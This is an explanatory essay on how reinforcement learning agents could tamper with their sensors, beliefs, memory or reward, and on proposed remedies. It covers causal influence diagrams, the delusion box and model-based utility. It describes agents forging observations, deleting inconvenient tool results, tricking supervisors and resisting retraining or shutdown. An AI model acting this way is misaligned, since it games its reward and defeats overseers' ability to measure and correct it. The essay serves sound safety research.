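# Preventing reinforcement learning agents from tampering with their own perception and state estimation

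## How a reinforcement learning agent forms its internal state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores how well things are going, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and now also language models that carry out tasks on computers. Such an agent rarely has direct access to the facts its task depends on. It uses inputs such as pixels, text or distance readings to compute an internal picture of the situation, then acts on that picture.

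Tampering means, roughly, that an agent changes a sensor, or its own memory or estimation procedure, in ways the designer did not intend. An agent that can do this may come to act on a false picture of the world, or to collect reward for one. The proposals for preventing tampering rest on a formal account of how an agent gets from observations to actions, most of which was developed before tampering became a concern.

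### The decision process

Suppose a robot's job is to push a diamond into a marked goal area. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated version of this task on a grid that also contains rocks, where the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The robot in this example has only one diamond to move, and it must rely on a camera that is sometimes wrong to tell whether the diamond has arrived.

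The *state* of the world, s, is everything that affects what happens next. For the robot, it can be just whether the diamond is in the goal area. At each time step the robot takes an *action* a, and the world moves to a new state s' with probability T(s'|s,a). The new state produces an *observation* o, here a camera reading of "diamond" or "no diamond", with probability O(o|s'), where O is the *observation function*. The agent may also receive a *reward*, and it aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. A *percept* is whatever the agent receives at one step, and the agent's *history* is the sequence of all its actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history.

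This arrangement is called a partially observed Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought the framework from operations research into artificial intelligence. A policy over whole histories is unwieldy because histories keep growing, so they split the agent into two parts. A *state estimator* summarizes the history as a *belief state*, and the policy takes only the belief state as input.

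Kaelbling and colleagues define a belief state as a probability for each possible state of the world. They reject using only the most likely state because an agent that is lost should behave differently from one that knows where it is, perhaps by asking for directions or reading a map. Once the agent has a belief state, nothing further in its history would help it predict the world or earn more reward, provided that the belief state was computed correctly.

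### The belief update

Let b(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s. After it takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

b'(s') ∝ O(o|s') Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of s', based on the states the world may have been in and how likely each was to lead to s'. The factor O(o|s') then weights each candidate state by how likely it was to produce the reading o. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The agent repeats this update, which is an application of Bayes' rule, at each time step.

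Suppose the camera is right 90% of the time, whether or not the diamond is there, and the robot stands still, so nothing moves. The robot's belief that the diamond is in the goal area starts at 0.5. A "diamond" reading gives the "in the goal area" state a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the other state a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the belief rises to 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. After a second "diamond" reading, the weights are 0.81 and 0.01, and the belief is about 0.988. A "no diamond" reading would then bring it back to 0.9.

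The robot's actions affect its belief through T. If the robot is sure that the diamond is outside the goal area, and gives it a push that moves it inside 80% of the time, its belief that the diamond is inside is 0.8 before it takes a reading. One "diamond" reading then raises that belief to about 0.97.

If the camera jams so that it always reads "diamond", and the robot knows this, the reading has probability 1 in both states, so the belief stays at 0.5 however many readings the robot takes. If the robot does not know, the estimator keeps using 0.9 and 0.1, and the belief rises to 0.9 after one reading, 0.988 after two, and towards certainty after more, even if there is no diamond. The estimator calculates correctly in both cases, but in the second its model of the camera is wrong. A smudge on the lens that looks like a diamond causes a milder version of the same mismatch, because the update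 assumes that the camera's errors are independent from one reading to the next, and a smudge produces the same error every time. To handle this properly, the designer would have to include the smudge in the state.

An agent that reasons this way will also give up some reward to gather information, without a separate instruction to be curious. In the best-known example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening a door without listening has an expected value of −45. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, at which point it assigns a probability of about 0.97 to the tiger being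 on that side. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent has to wait for a difference of five. Less reliable observations therefore reduce the agent's reward, which gives it some reason to protect its sensors.

Planning over beliefs requires a reward for each belief. Kaelbling and colleagues use the average ρ(b,a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s,a), where R(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. They remark that the agent then seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the estimator uses a correct model of the world and the sensors, so the beliefs match the true probabilities and ρ matches the true expected reward. This answer is sufficient for a fixed, correct estimator, but it does not address what happens when the agent's own actions can change the estimator.

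### Belief states in learned agents

Few working agents store an explicit table of probabilities, because the exact update requires T and O, which designers seldom know, and becomes intractable when the state space is large. A common substitute is a recurrent neural network, which processes the history one step at a time and passes a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Like the belief, the hidden state at each step depends on its previous value, the last action and the latest observation.

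*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) tested whether the likeness between hidden states and beliefs goes any deeper. The researchers trained recurrent networks to estimate the long-run reward of each action in mazes and hill-walking tasks where they could compute the belief, exactly or approximately, for comparison. Although the training objective did not include beliefs, the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs (a measure of how much one reveals about the other) rose as the networks learned, and agents whose networks had higher mutual information tended to earn more reward. For beliefs about variables that did not affect the best action, mutual information fell during training. A learned belief state therefore tends to keep information that is useful for earning reward, and a designer has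 no guarantee that it contains anything else.

Language models can also form internal beliefs about hidden states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, fed six open models long strings of letters generated by 40 random processes with hidden states. A simple linear readout of the models' internal activations recovered the correct probabilities over those hidden states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). When the researchers overwrote that part of the activations with an unrelated belief, the models' predictions got substantially worse, so the models were using that part to make predictions. However, these models only predicted letters and had no actions to choose.

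The link between an agent's internal state and its actions is less clear. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk through a small grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model reasoned, they could decode from its activations with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open, but its moves were often poor given what it represented. After reasoning, its moves agreed better with the decoded belief, although that belief had become less sharp. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on an inferred model of what the agent values. Before reasoning, this inferred model correctly predicted only 29% of new moves, with four moves to choose from. But a trained network evidently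 need not have a clear boundary between its state estimator and its policy. Some designers build that boundary in. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the opaque hidden state of a recurrent agent with an explicit estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives a robot controller a separate belief module that works much like a state estimator.

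Agents also differ in how they use the belief. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) gives the usual distinction between model-based and model-free agents. A *model-based* agent plans with an explicit model of its environment, so the robot would simulate several pushes and compare where the diamond ends up. A *model-free* agent learns only to estimate how much reward each available action will bring, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The distinction is not sharp, since good estimates may require something like a model inside the network, and the networks that Lambrechts and colleagues found to track beliefs were model-free. It still matters in practice because some remedies for tampering need access to an explicit model. In the model-based agents of the reward-tampering paper, a *predictive model* serves as the state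 estimator. It forecasts future observations, and its belief state may be a probability distribution or the internal state of a recurrent network.

### Causal influence diagrams

The robot's camera and computer are part of the world it acts on. Whether it can gain by interfering with them is a question about cause and effect, which much of the formal work answers using *causal influence diagrams*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the full definitions. A diagram has decision nodes, usually squares, for the agent's actions; utility nodes, usually diamonds, for the rewards it optimizes; and chance nodes, usually circles, for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node it comes from may causally influence the node it points to. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which shows what the agent can observe when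 it makes that decision, and the policy can depend only on those observations.

If a person standing by the goal area gives the robot its reward, the robot's first action influences the state, and the state influences both the reward and the camera image. A dotted arrow runs from the image to the second action, which influences the next state and the next reward.

An *instrumental goal* is something that the agent can bring about and that raises its reward. Under the path rule, influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. This is because the agent can't affect X without a path from a decision to X, and changing X can't affect a reward without a path from X to that reward. Formally, the agent has what Everitt and Carey's group call an *instrumental control incentive* on X only if, under every optimal policy,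 letting the decision affect X alone, with its other effects held fixed, would change expected reward.

They illustrate the rule with a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The posts it shows influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so there is a path from the posts through the opinions to the reward, and the system may earn more reward by shifting the opinions. Suppose the designers instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the *original* user. The system can still change the user's opinions, but no path leads from the changed opinions to its reward.

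A missing path rules out a goal, but a path that is present shows only that one thing *can* depend on another. For example, the diagram may have an arrow from the robot's arm to the camera even though this particular arm is too short to reach it. *Agent Incentives* proves that, for diagrams with a single decision, no rule based on the diagram alone can be more precise, because for every diagram with such a path there is some choice of probabilities under which the incentive is real. Determining whether the incentive exists in a particular case, and how strong it is, requires the numbers as well as the diagram. A missing path proves nothing if the designer has left out an arrow for a dependence that exists in the real world.

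An incentive in this sense is also distinct from a motive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable from why a given agent chose its policy. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the first question to compare training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent a control incentive on every later state and reward. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes those incentives by rewarding each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of its usefulness. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

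If a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence it is to make it more informative about something else. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a system that recommends how much a person should eat, based on a step count from a fitness tracker. Better tracker firmware doesn't directly improve the person's fitness, but it makes the step count more accurate, which leads to better advice. Increasing the person's physical activity, by contrast, improves fitness whatever the system recommends.

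The rule holds because the agent already chooses how to respond to what it sees. If a doctored image would lead the robot to stop pushing, and stopping were a good idea, the robot could stop without it. Doctoring the image gives the robot no new option and may destroy information it needs. So the robot gains nothing by sticking a picture of a diamond over the lens, as long as the person by the goal area gives the reward and the image only guides the robot's next move. If a program instead computes the reward from the camera image, the robot's action can affect the reward through the image without going through any later action, and neither rule then excludes putting the picture over the lens.

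In a diagram of the standard decision process, no arrows lead into the estimator or the policy. The process treats the agent as outside the world and assumes that the world affects it only through observations. Everitt and Hutter drop that assumption for what they call embedded agents, whose internals the environment can damage or rewrite. In their version, the agent's next policy depends on its current policy, the state of the world and the action it has just taken.

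## What counts as tampering with perception, and what protection could mean

When an agent's internals are part of the environment it acts on, a percept can go wrong at several points before the agent uses it to make a decision, and the agent may be able to influence most of those points.

### Where an agent can interfere

Suppose a program on the diamond-pushing robot's own computer calculates its reward from either the camera reading or the belief. Information then passes from the goal area through the camera and the state estimator to the belief stored in memory, and from there to the reward and the robot's next push.

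The robot could interfere with the scene by putting a cardboard diamond in the goal area. It could interfere with the sensor by sticking a picture on the lens or rewriting the camera's software. It could replace the state estimator with one that treats every reading as proof of a diamond, or change the number in memory. It could also edit the reward program, which raises the reward without creating a false picture of the world. This is called reward function tampering, and it matters here mainly as a contrast.

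Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) propose a similar classification in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They use *wireheading* to mean that an agent corrupts its own internals to get maximal reward without doing the designer's task. At each stage they separate a procedure from its output: the observation function from the observation, the belief-update routine from the belief, and the reward function from the reward. Their example is a cleaning robot that gets more reward when it believes the room is tidier. It could find the belief in memory and edit it, or replace the update routine with one that always returns the most rewarding belief. They leave out the scene because they treat any action on the outside world as legitimate.

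How long the damage lasts depends partly on whether the agent changes a procedure or only its output. Suppose the diamond robot's belief that the diamond is present is 0.1, and the robot overwrites this with 0.99. If the estimator still works and the camera is right 90% of the time, three more "no diamond" readings bring the belief down to about 0.12. (If the robot writes in exactly 1, no reading will ever lower it, because the probability of "no diamond" is then zero, and Bayes' rule can only multiply that zero.) If the robot instead starts from 0.5 and swaps the 0.9 and the 0.1 in the estimator's model of the camera, each "no diamond" reading pushes the belief up, first to 0.9 and then to 0.988, although the camera is working and there is no diamond.

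### Before and after the percept arrives

*Observation tampering* is interference with the scene or the sensor before the percept arrives. *Belief tampering* is interference with the estimator, the belief or the memory afterwards. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter list the two as separate problems in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*.

One reason to distinguish observation tampering from belief tampering is that observation tampering leaves the agent with an accurate record of what it received. A good estimator can then discount readings it has reason to distrust, which is how the robot that knew its camera was jammed kept its belief at 0.5. Belief tampering changes the record or the procedure for interpreting it, so the agent would have to rely on the altered part to detect the tampering.

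Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so an agent can run it on any input, including an imagined one. A sensor is much harder to query this way because its input is the state of the world. A state estimator can be queried like a reward function, so some remedies work for it that don't work for a camera.

The same distinction applies to language-model agents, which work from a *context*, the text the model can currently see. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) distinguishes filtering a tool's output before the model sees it from editing the context afterwards, when the model can use conclusions it drew from the output. A filter that drops a failed software test prevents the model from perceiving the failure, whereas a model that reads about the failure and then deletes it is changing its memory.

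Here "belief tampering" always refers to the agent's own beliefs. Some writers on AI alignment use the term for a different problem, in which an AI system manipulates the beliefs of the people who train or supervise it. Everitt and Hutter give an example of that problem, though not under that name, in which an AI gives its supervisor false memories of a good deed that the AI has yet to be rewarded for. A design that removes an agent's reason to edit its own estimator may still leave it a reason to mislead its supervisor.

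### The intended range

Everitt and colleagues model the relation between the world and the observation with one equation:

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

O_t is the observation at time t. S_t describes the features of the world that matter to the task, such as where the diamond is, along with anything else that Θ^O_t leaves out. Θ^O_t is a parameter that describes how those features currently show up in the observation. Observation tampering occurs if the agent influences Θ^O_t so that it takes a value outside an intended range. (Their own term is "RF-input tampering", because the observation is the input to the reward function.)

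In the grid version of the diamond task, the agent sees only four tiles at a time. Whenever it steps on a particular square, a fake diamond appears over one of the four tiles in its view and stays in that position in the view as the agent moves. Θ^O_t records which of the four tiles have fakes on them, and any fake puts its value outside the intended range.

They define the relation between features and observation, somewhat loosely, by what would happen if someone intervened on a feature. If a person takes the diamond out of the goal area, the reading from a working camera pointed at the area changes, while the reading from a camera with a picture of a diamond over the lens stays the same.

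The definition can be extended to belief tampering. The belief state depends on the history and on a parameter Θ^PM_t that describes the agent's current estimator, or predictive model. Belief tampering would mean that the agent pushes this parameter, the stored history, or the stored belief outside the range the designer intended.

### Hard cases

When the robot turns its head, the relation between the diamond and the image changes, because a diamond behind the robot no longer shows up. Everitt and colleagues use this case to explain why the definition needs a range of acceptable settings instead of a ban on change. But a range that applies to a single time step doesn't prevent every problem. A vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing dirt could point its camera only at clean parts of the room, even though each camera angle is acceptable by itself. Everitt and Hutter class this as a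 misleading observation, not a corrupted one. To prevent it, the designer would need to restrict whole sequences of settings, or compute the reward in a way that doesn't reward looking away.

A picture held in front of the lens raises a different difficulty because, in one sense, the camera hasn't changed and still shows whatever is in front of it. This is why Everitt and colleagues define the relation in terms of task-relevant features and not the full state of the world. The image still matches the full state, which now includes the picture, but it no longer depends on the diamond. The cardboard diamond in the goal area is tampering for the same reason if it hides whether a real one is there. If the robot's software can't tell cardboard from diamond, the robot is more naturally described as exploiting a weakness in the software without changing anything.

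The same ambiguity affects a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to be at its destination. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter classified this as misspecification of the observation function, because the receiver had an error from the start. The later reward-tampering paper lists the same bug as an example of tampering. Both classifications are defensible. If the car triggers a fault that leaves the receiver in a new mode, it has changed Θ^O_t. If the receiver has always given the wrong position under one particular bridge, and the car parks there, then Θ^O_t is unchanged and the car has found a state where the receiver fails. The right description depends on how much of the receiver's behaviour the modeller puts into Θ^O_t and how much into S_t.

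Ordinary retraining often changes the estimator a great deal, but nobody would call it tampering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering, correction by the user and accidents by what initiated the change. This works when engineers retrain the model between runs. It works less well when an agent keeps learning while it acts, because its actions determine which observations it learns from, so every action has some influence on its future estimator. The designer then has to specify which kinds of influence are part of the agent's task.

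Deliberate forgetting used to be a rather artificial example, but some agents are now designed to do it. *Memory as Action* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to edit their own working memory. The agent's action set includes both task steps and edits to its context, and an edit can replace old material with a summary. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, treats updating and deleting memories as normal ways for an agent to correct itself and reduce noise, with a learning signal such as task success guiding what it forgets. If the agent's score depends on what is in its memory, the same mechanism could teach it to delete whatever lowers the score.

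The designer therefore has to specify which deletions are allowed. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* sets these limits in the interface. The agent may drop individual tool results from its context, but the system automatically archives the exact originals, and the agent can't use these edits to alter the user's instructions, the system's instructions or its own earlier messages. This is about as close as current practice comes to a written intended range for memory. However, the interface doesn't restrict motive, so an agent may drop a tool result because it is inconvenient as well as because the agent has finished with it.

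An agent that upgrades its own software may make its beliefs more accurate. Majha and colleagues define vulnerability to wireheading by comparing the agent with one that can affect only the outside world, and they count any action on the agent's own observation function or estimator as wireheading. They admit that this may wrongly include desirable repairs, such as an agent improving how it collects data, but add that allowing such repairs makes the agent less predictable. A definition based on an intended range can allow the software upgrade, but only if the designer thought of it, or stated the range in terms of accuracy and can measure it.

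### Why the physics does not settle it

In all these cases the answer depended on what the designer wanted. Everitt and colleagues state that a standard decision process is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, and the same is true of observations. Combining the task features and the sensor setting into one state, X_t = (S_t, Θ^O_t), gives an ordinary partially observed Markov decision process. The agent's actions, the probabilities of each observation and reward, and the optimal policies are unchanged. But those probabilities don't identify which part of X_t is the sensor setting, or which settings are acceptable. Two factories could run identical robots that can slide a filter over their lenses. If one factory installed the filter to reduce glare and the other wants the lens left clear, the same movement is normal operation in the first and tampering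 in the second.

In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argues that whether an AI is wireheading depends on what its developers want. In his example, a person tests an AI by pressing a button when it seems to behave well, and the button determines the AI's reward. The AI tricks the person into pressing it, which looks like wireheading. The same software and behaviour would not look like wireheading if the person were a meddlesome government inspector whom the developers wanted out of the building, and pressing the button got rid of the inspector.

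Some cases remain borderline even when the goal is known. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong proposes that an agent wireheads when it manipulates a narrow channel that was supposed to measure its goal instead of moving towards the goal. An AI tasked with raising air pressure would clearly be wireheading if it built a small dome around each barometer and pumped in air, but not if it built one dome around the whole planet. Since the small domes could grow and merge, he concludes that some cases in between must be unclear. A commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the unclear cases might rarely come up in practice. That seems plausible for domes, but less so for the GPS receiver, where the unclear case is the realistic one.

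*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that can affect what a human sees, and defines interference almost without reference to intentions. An action by the assistant interferes with observations if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward, but would give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness, could generate the second from the first without knowledge of the state, and no such rule could generate the first from the second. Checking this requires only the probabilities in the decision process.

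Applied to the robot's own camera, their definition gives reasonable answers in some cases but not all. If the robot covers the lens for one step and gains nothing else, that is interference, since anyone with the clear image could reproduce the covered one by throwing the image away. If the robot instead makes the camera swap its two readings for one step, that is not interference, because swapping the reading back recovers all the original information. But an estimator that doesn't know about the swap will take the reading as evidence for the opposite of the truth. Lasting damage is also hard to classify, because if the condition of the camera is part of the state, no harmless action has the same effect on the state.

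Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere in this sense to pass on private information, so interference is not always misbehaviour. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy and how the game works can still form accurate probabilities, although with less certainty. Their definition therefore measures lost information. The intended range is meant to exclude falsified information as well, but someone has to specify that range, and any guarantee against tampering is relative to what they specify.

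### Four meanings of "cannot modify"

Even with an agreed range, the claim that an agent "cannot modify its estimator" can mean four different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Protection may mean that no sequence of actions available to the agent can change the estimator, perhaps because the estimator runs on separate hardware. The standard decision process assumes this, but in a real system it is an engineering claim that work on isolation supports. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. An agent restrained only by a barrier may also still have a strong incentive to look for a gap in it.

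Protection may instead mean that the agent could change its estimator but would gain nothing by doing so. In a causal influence diagram, a path leads from the agent's action to the estimator, but none continues from there to the rewards it is optimizing. The main such result in the reward-tampering paper concerns *TI-ignoring* agents, which plan as if their later selves will keep using the current estimator. ("TI" stands for time-inconsistency, the change in preferred behaviour that a new estimator can cause.) Such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future estimator if a fixed function computes its reward from its beliefs and the estimator is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The approach is attractive because this holds however capable the agent is. But the agent is only indifferent to changes in its estimator, so it may damage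 the estimator as a side effect of something else, and it has no reason to repair it or to stop anyone else from changing it. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent of this type also won't try to upgrade itself, because it gives no weight to how better software would improve its later decisions.

A third possibility is that the agent actively guards its estimator. *TI-considering* agents take into account that a later self with a different estimator might act differently. Under the same assumptions, such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present estimator, so that its later actions continue to serve its present objective. This could protect the estimator from accidents and hackers, but it could also lead the agent to resist engineers who try to retrain it. Everitt and Hutter point out that, if an agent's planning method can be changed, an indifferent agent will not resist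 being turned into a guarding one, but a guarding agent will resist the reverse change. This gives a designer who is unsure which kind to build some reason to start with an indifferent agent.

Finally, a claim of protection may mean only that a change to the estimator would be detected. This can hold even if the agent is able to tamper and has a strong incentive to do so. Outside checks, such as comparing the running estimator with a trusted copy, support this claim if the agent can't reach the copy or the program that compares them. The agent itself may be unable to detect a change, because it would have to rely on a memory that may also have been rewritten. Detection protects the agent's decisions only if somebody can restore the estimator before the agent acts on its altered beliefs.

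## Falsified observations and rewards computed from beliefs

Even if an agent's state estimator is completely secure, the agent can still feed it false observations. If reward depends on what the agent observes, this may be the easiest way to get more of it. Researchers have proposed computing reward from the agent's whole history or its beliefs instead, so that falsifying an observation no longer increases the reward.

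### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the extreme case, in which the agent has complete control over its inputs. They split the environment into an inner environment, which contains the task, and a *delusion box*, which applies a function d: O → O to every observation from the inner environment before the agent receives it. The agent writes this function itself, since each action consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged. For the diamond robot, the ordinary action might be a push, and the program might be "report a diamond whatever the camera shows".

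Ring and Orseau's agents are idealized planners based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent. Such an agent starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, discards the environments that its history rules out, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run such an agent, but it indicates what unlimited planning ability would lead to. Ring and Orseau compare four versions with different utilities.

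The reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and that reward is its utility. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box. If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, its expected reward per step is at least P, because it receives 1 if the box exists. If it leaves the box alone, its expected reward is at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the average reward it expects from ordinary work if the box exists, and the second term assumes it would get the full reward of 1 if the box doesn't exist. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% if r̄ is 0.9.

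The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations pass a test, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose that forging the right observations takes m steps and succeeds with probability P, and that producing them by real work takes l steps. Forging is worth at least P·2^(−m) and real work at most 2^(−l), so the agent forges if P > 2^(m−l). If forging takes one step and the work takes five, the agent forges if P is above 1/16. If forging takes at least as long as the work, P can't exceed the threshold, so the argument doesn't show that the agent will forge.

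The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Forging a string of zeros lets it predict every observation, which it can't do in the inner environment. The agent also learns that it has a box before it learns how the rest of the world works, because "some environment with a box" has a higher prior probability than any particular environment with a box, and the agent makes fewer wrong predictions before settling on a more probable hypothesis. Once it considers the box more likely than not to exist, it uses the box to replace its observations with predictable ones.

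Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, will not consistently use the box. Its utility rises as its history rules out more possible environments. The agent wrote the box's program itself, so the program's output can't rule out any environment that contains a box. Only the inner environment can do that. They conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

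They present these results as "statements" with "arguments". Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, remarks that the arguments about the first three agents "are not complete proofs", although they look formal. One gap is that the reinforcement learning argument assumes without proof that the agent has explored enough to be confident about the box. This hardly affects the conclusion for an agent that does find the box, because ordinary work can't earn more than the maximum reward, which the agent could forge. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is less secure. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it may depend on the box being unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability, and on the inner environment being hard to predict. He also objects that this agent has a very specialized utility, whereas designers need a remedy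 that works for agents with other jobs.

The reinforcement learning agent can use the box to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can't. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program does nothing useful, the optimal reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code, because the box guarantees it full reward for as long as its code survives. An agent that deludes itself may therefore still be well informed and hard to switch off.

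### Shared and separate sensors

If a program computes the diamond robot's reward from its camera image, the robot can increase its current reward by covering the lens with a picture. But the robot also uses the image to steer, and the picture hides the rocks and the route. Everitt and colleagues point out that this gives the agent some reason to keep its observations informative.

The strength of this reason depends on how much the robot still needs to see. Covering the lens is a serious handicap if the robot has to find its way between rocks before it can earn any reward, but makes almost no difference if it is already parked in front of the goal area. The robot could also look around first, memorize the route, and then cover the lens.

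Suppose the designer now mounts a second camera above the goal area and uses it only to compute the reward. The robot doesn't steer by this camera, so it loses no useful information by covering it, and the clear view from its first camera makes the second easier to reach. The reinforcement learning agent with the delusion box is in the same position, because its reward is a separate part of the observation that it can overwrite without losing the rest. A separate sensor may still be worth having if the agent can't get to it, but if it can, the separation removes its only reason to leave the sensor alone.

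### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function that depends only on the latest image can't distinguish a diamond from a picture of one. A *history-based* reward function uses the whole sequence of actions and observations. A robot may be able to forge the camera image, but the history will also include the actions it took to do so.

Everitt and colleagues argue that this is enough in principle, provided that some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action for each history, so the reward function can use the record to compute what the policy would have done at every step and compare this with what the agent did. It gives a reward of 1 per step as long as every action so far matches, and 0 from the first mismatch onward. The agent then maximizes its reward by following the policy, which does the task. If it deviated to stick a picture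 on the lens, it would get no further reward.

This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but it is of little use to a designer, who would already need the policy to construct the function and could install that policy directly. Designers use reinforcement learning because they can recognize success without knowing the best way to achieve it. A useful history-based reward function would have to detect success from observations that the agent can influence, which raises the separate question of what anyone can learn from corrupted evidence.

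The condition that a reliable policy exists is weak, but in a random or unfamiliar environment it usually requires observations to carry some information about the task. A history-based reward also doesn't prevent the agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function no longer determines the reward after it is replaced.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's alternative starts from his own motives. He can't see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film, his observations are false in a sense, but he treats them as make-believe and they don't change his picture of the real world. He cares about the state of the world according to his mental model, and observations matter because they keep the model accurate.

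He proposes to compute an agent's utility in two steps. The agent first looks for the model q that best explains its history h, which is the one that maximizes

P(h|q) ρ(q)

where P(h|q) is the probability that the model would produce the observations in h given the agent's actions, and ρ(q) is a prior that favours short models. It then computes the utility of the history from the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z|h,q) u_q(h,z)

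Here z is a possible sequence of the model's hidden states, and u_q(h,z) is the utility if that sequence actually occurred. Kaelbling and colleagues use the same kind of average to turn a belief into a reward, except that here the agent has to learn the model. The history must include the agent's actions as well as its observations, because otherwise the model couldn't represent that the agent produced some of those observations itself.

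Hibbard illustrates the proposal with two small worlds. In the first, three true-or-false variables follow fixed rules, except that one of them takes the opposite value 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The agent also has a switch that replaces both observed values with values the agent chooses, which makes the switch a delusion box.

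During a training period, the agent sees the two values run through a repeating sequence of seven steps, which two true-or-false variables could not produce alone. If it turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the sequence has usually continued in the background without losing count. The simplest model that explains this has hidden variables that the switch doesn't affect. Once the agent's utility depends on one of those hidden variables, using the switch only makes its guesses worse. Hibbard's book gives an accuracy of 0.99 with the switch off and 0.5 with it on. (By his own rules the agent could be right every time with the switch off, because the third variable copies the previous value of one that the agent sees. The comparison comes out the same way.)

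In the second world, the agent must guess the next value of a variable it can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that keeps watching is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 3.5/4 = 0.875. With the switch on, it averages 0.5. If the utility compared the guess with the *observation* instead of the variable's actual value, the agent could score 1 by using the switch to make every observation match its guess, so it would turn the switch on.

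Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this by example and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. In both worlds the agent's utility depends on guessing well, so it always has a use for information. He notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no value on further observations, so it would neither gain nor lose by using the delusion box. He replies that the real universe is random enough that agents will keep observing it.

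A harder problem is that the designer has to specify the utility before the agent has learned a model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find something in its learned model that matches the description of John Smith and something that matches his health, but the description may match nothing, or several things. Even in the first toy world, "the variable that is not observed" identifies the right variable only because the model contains exactly one unobserved variable. Hibbard thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to write workable descriptions, but concedes that the method fails if they know nothing about the environment.

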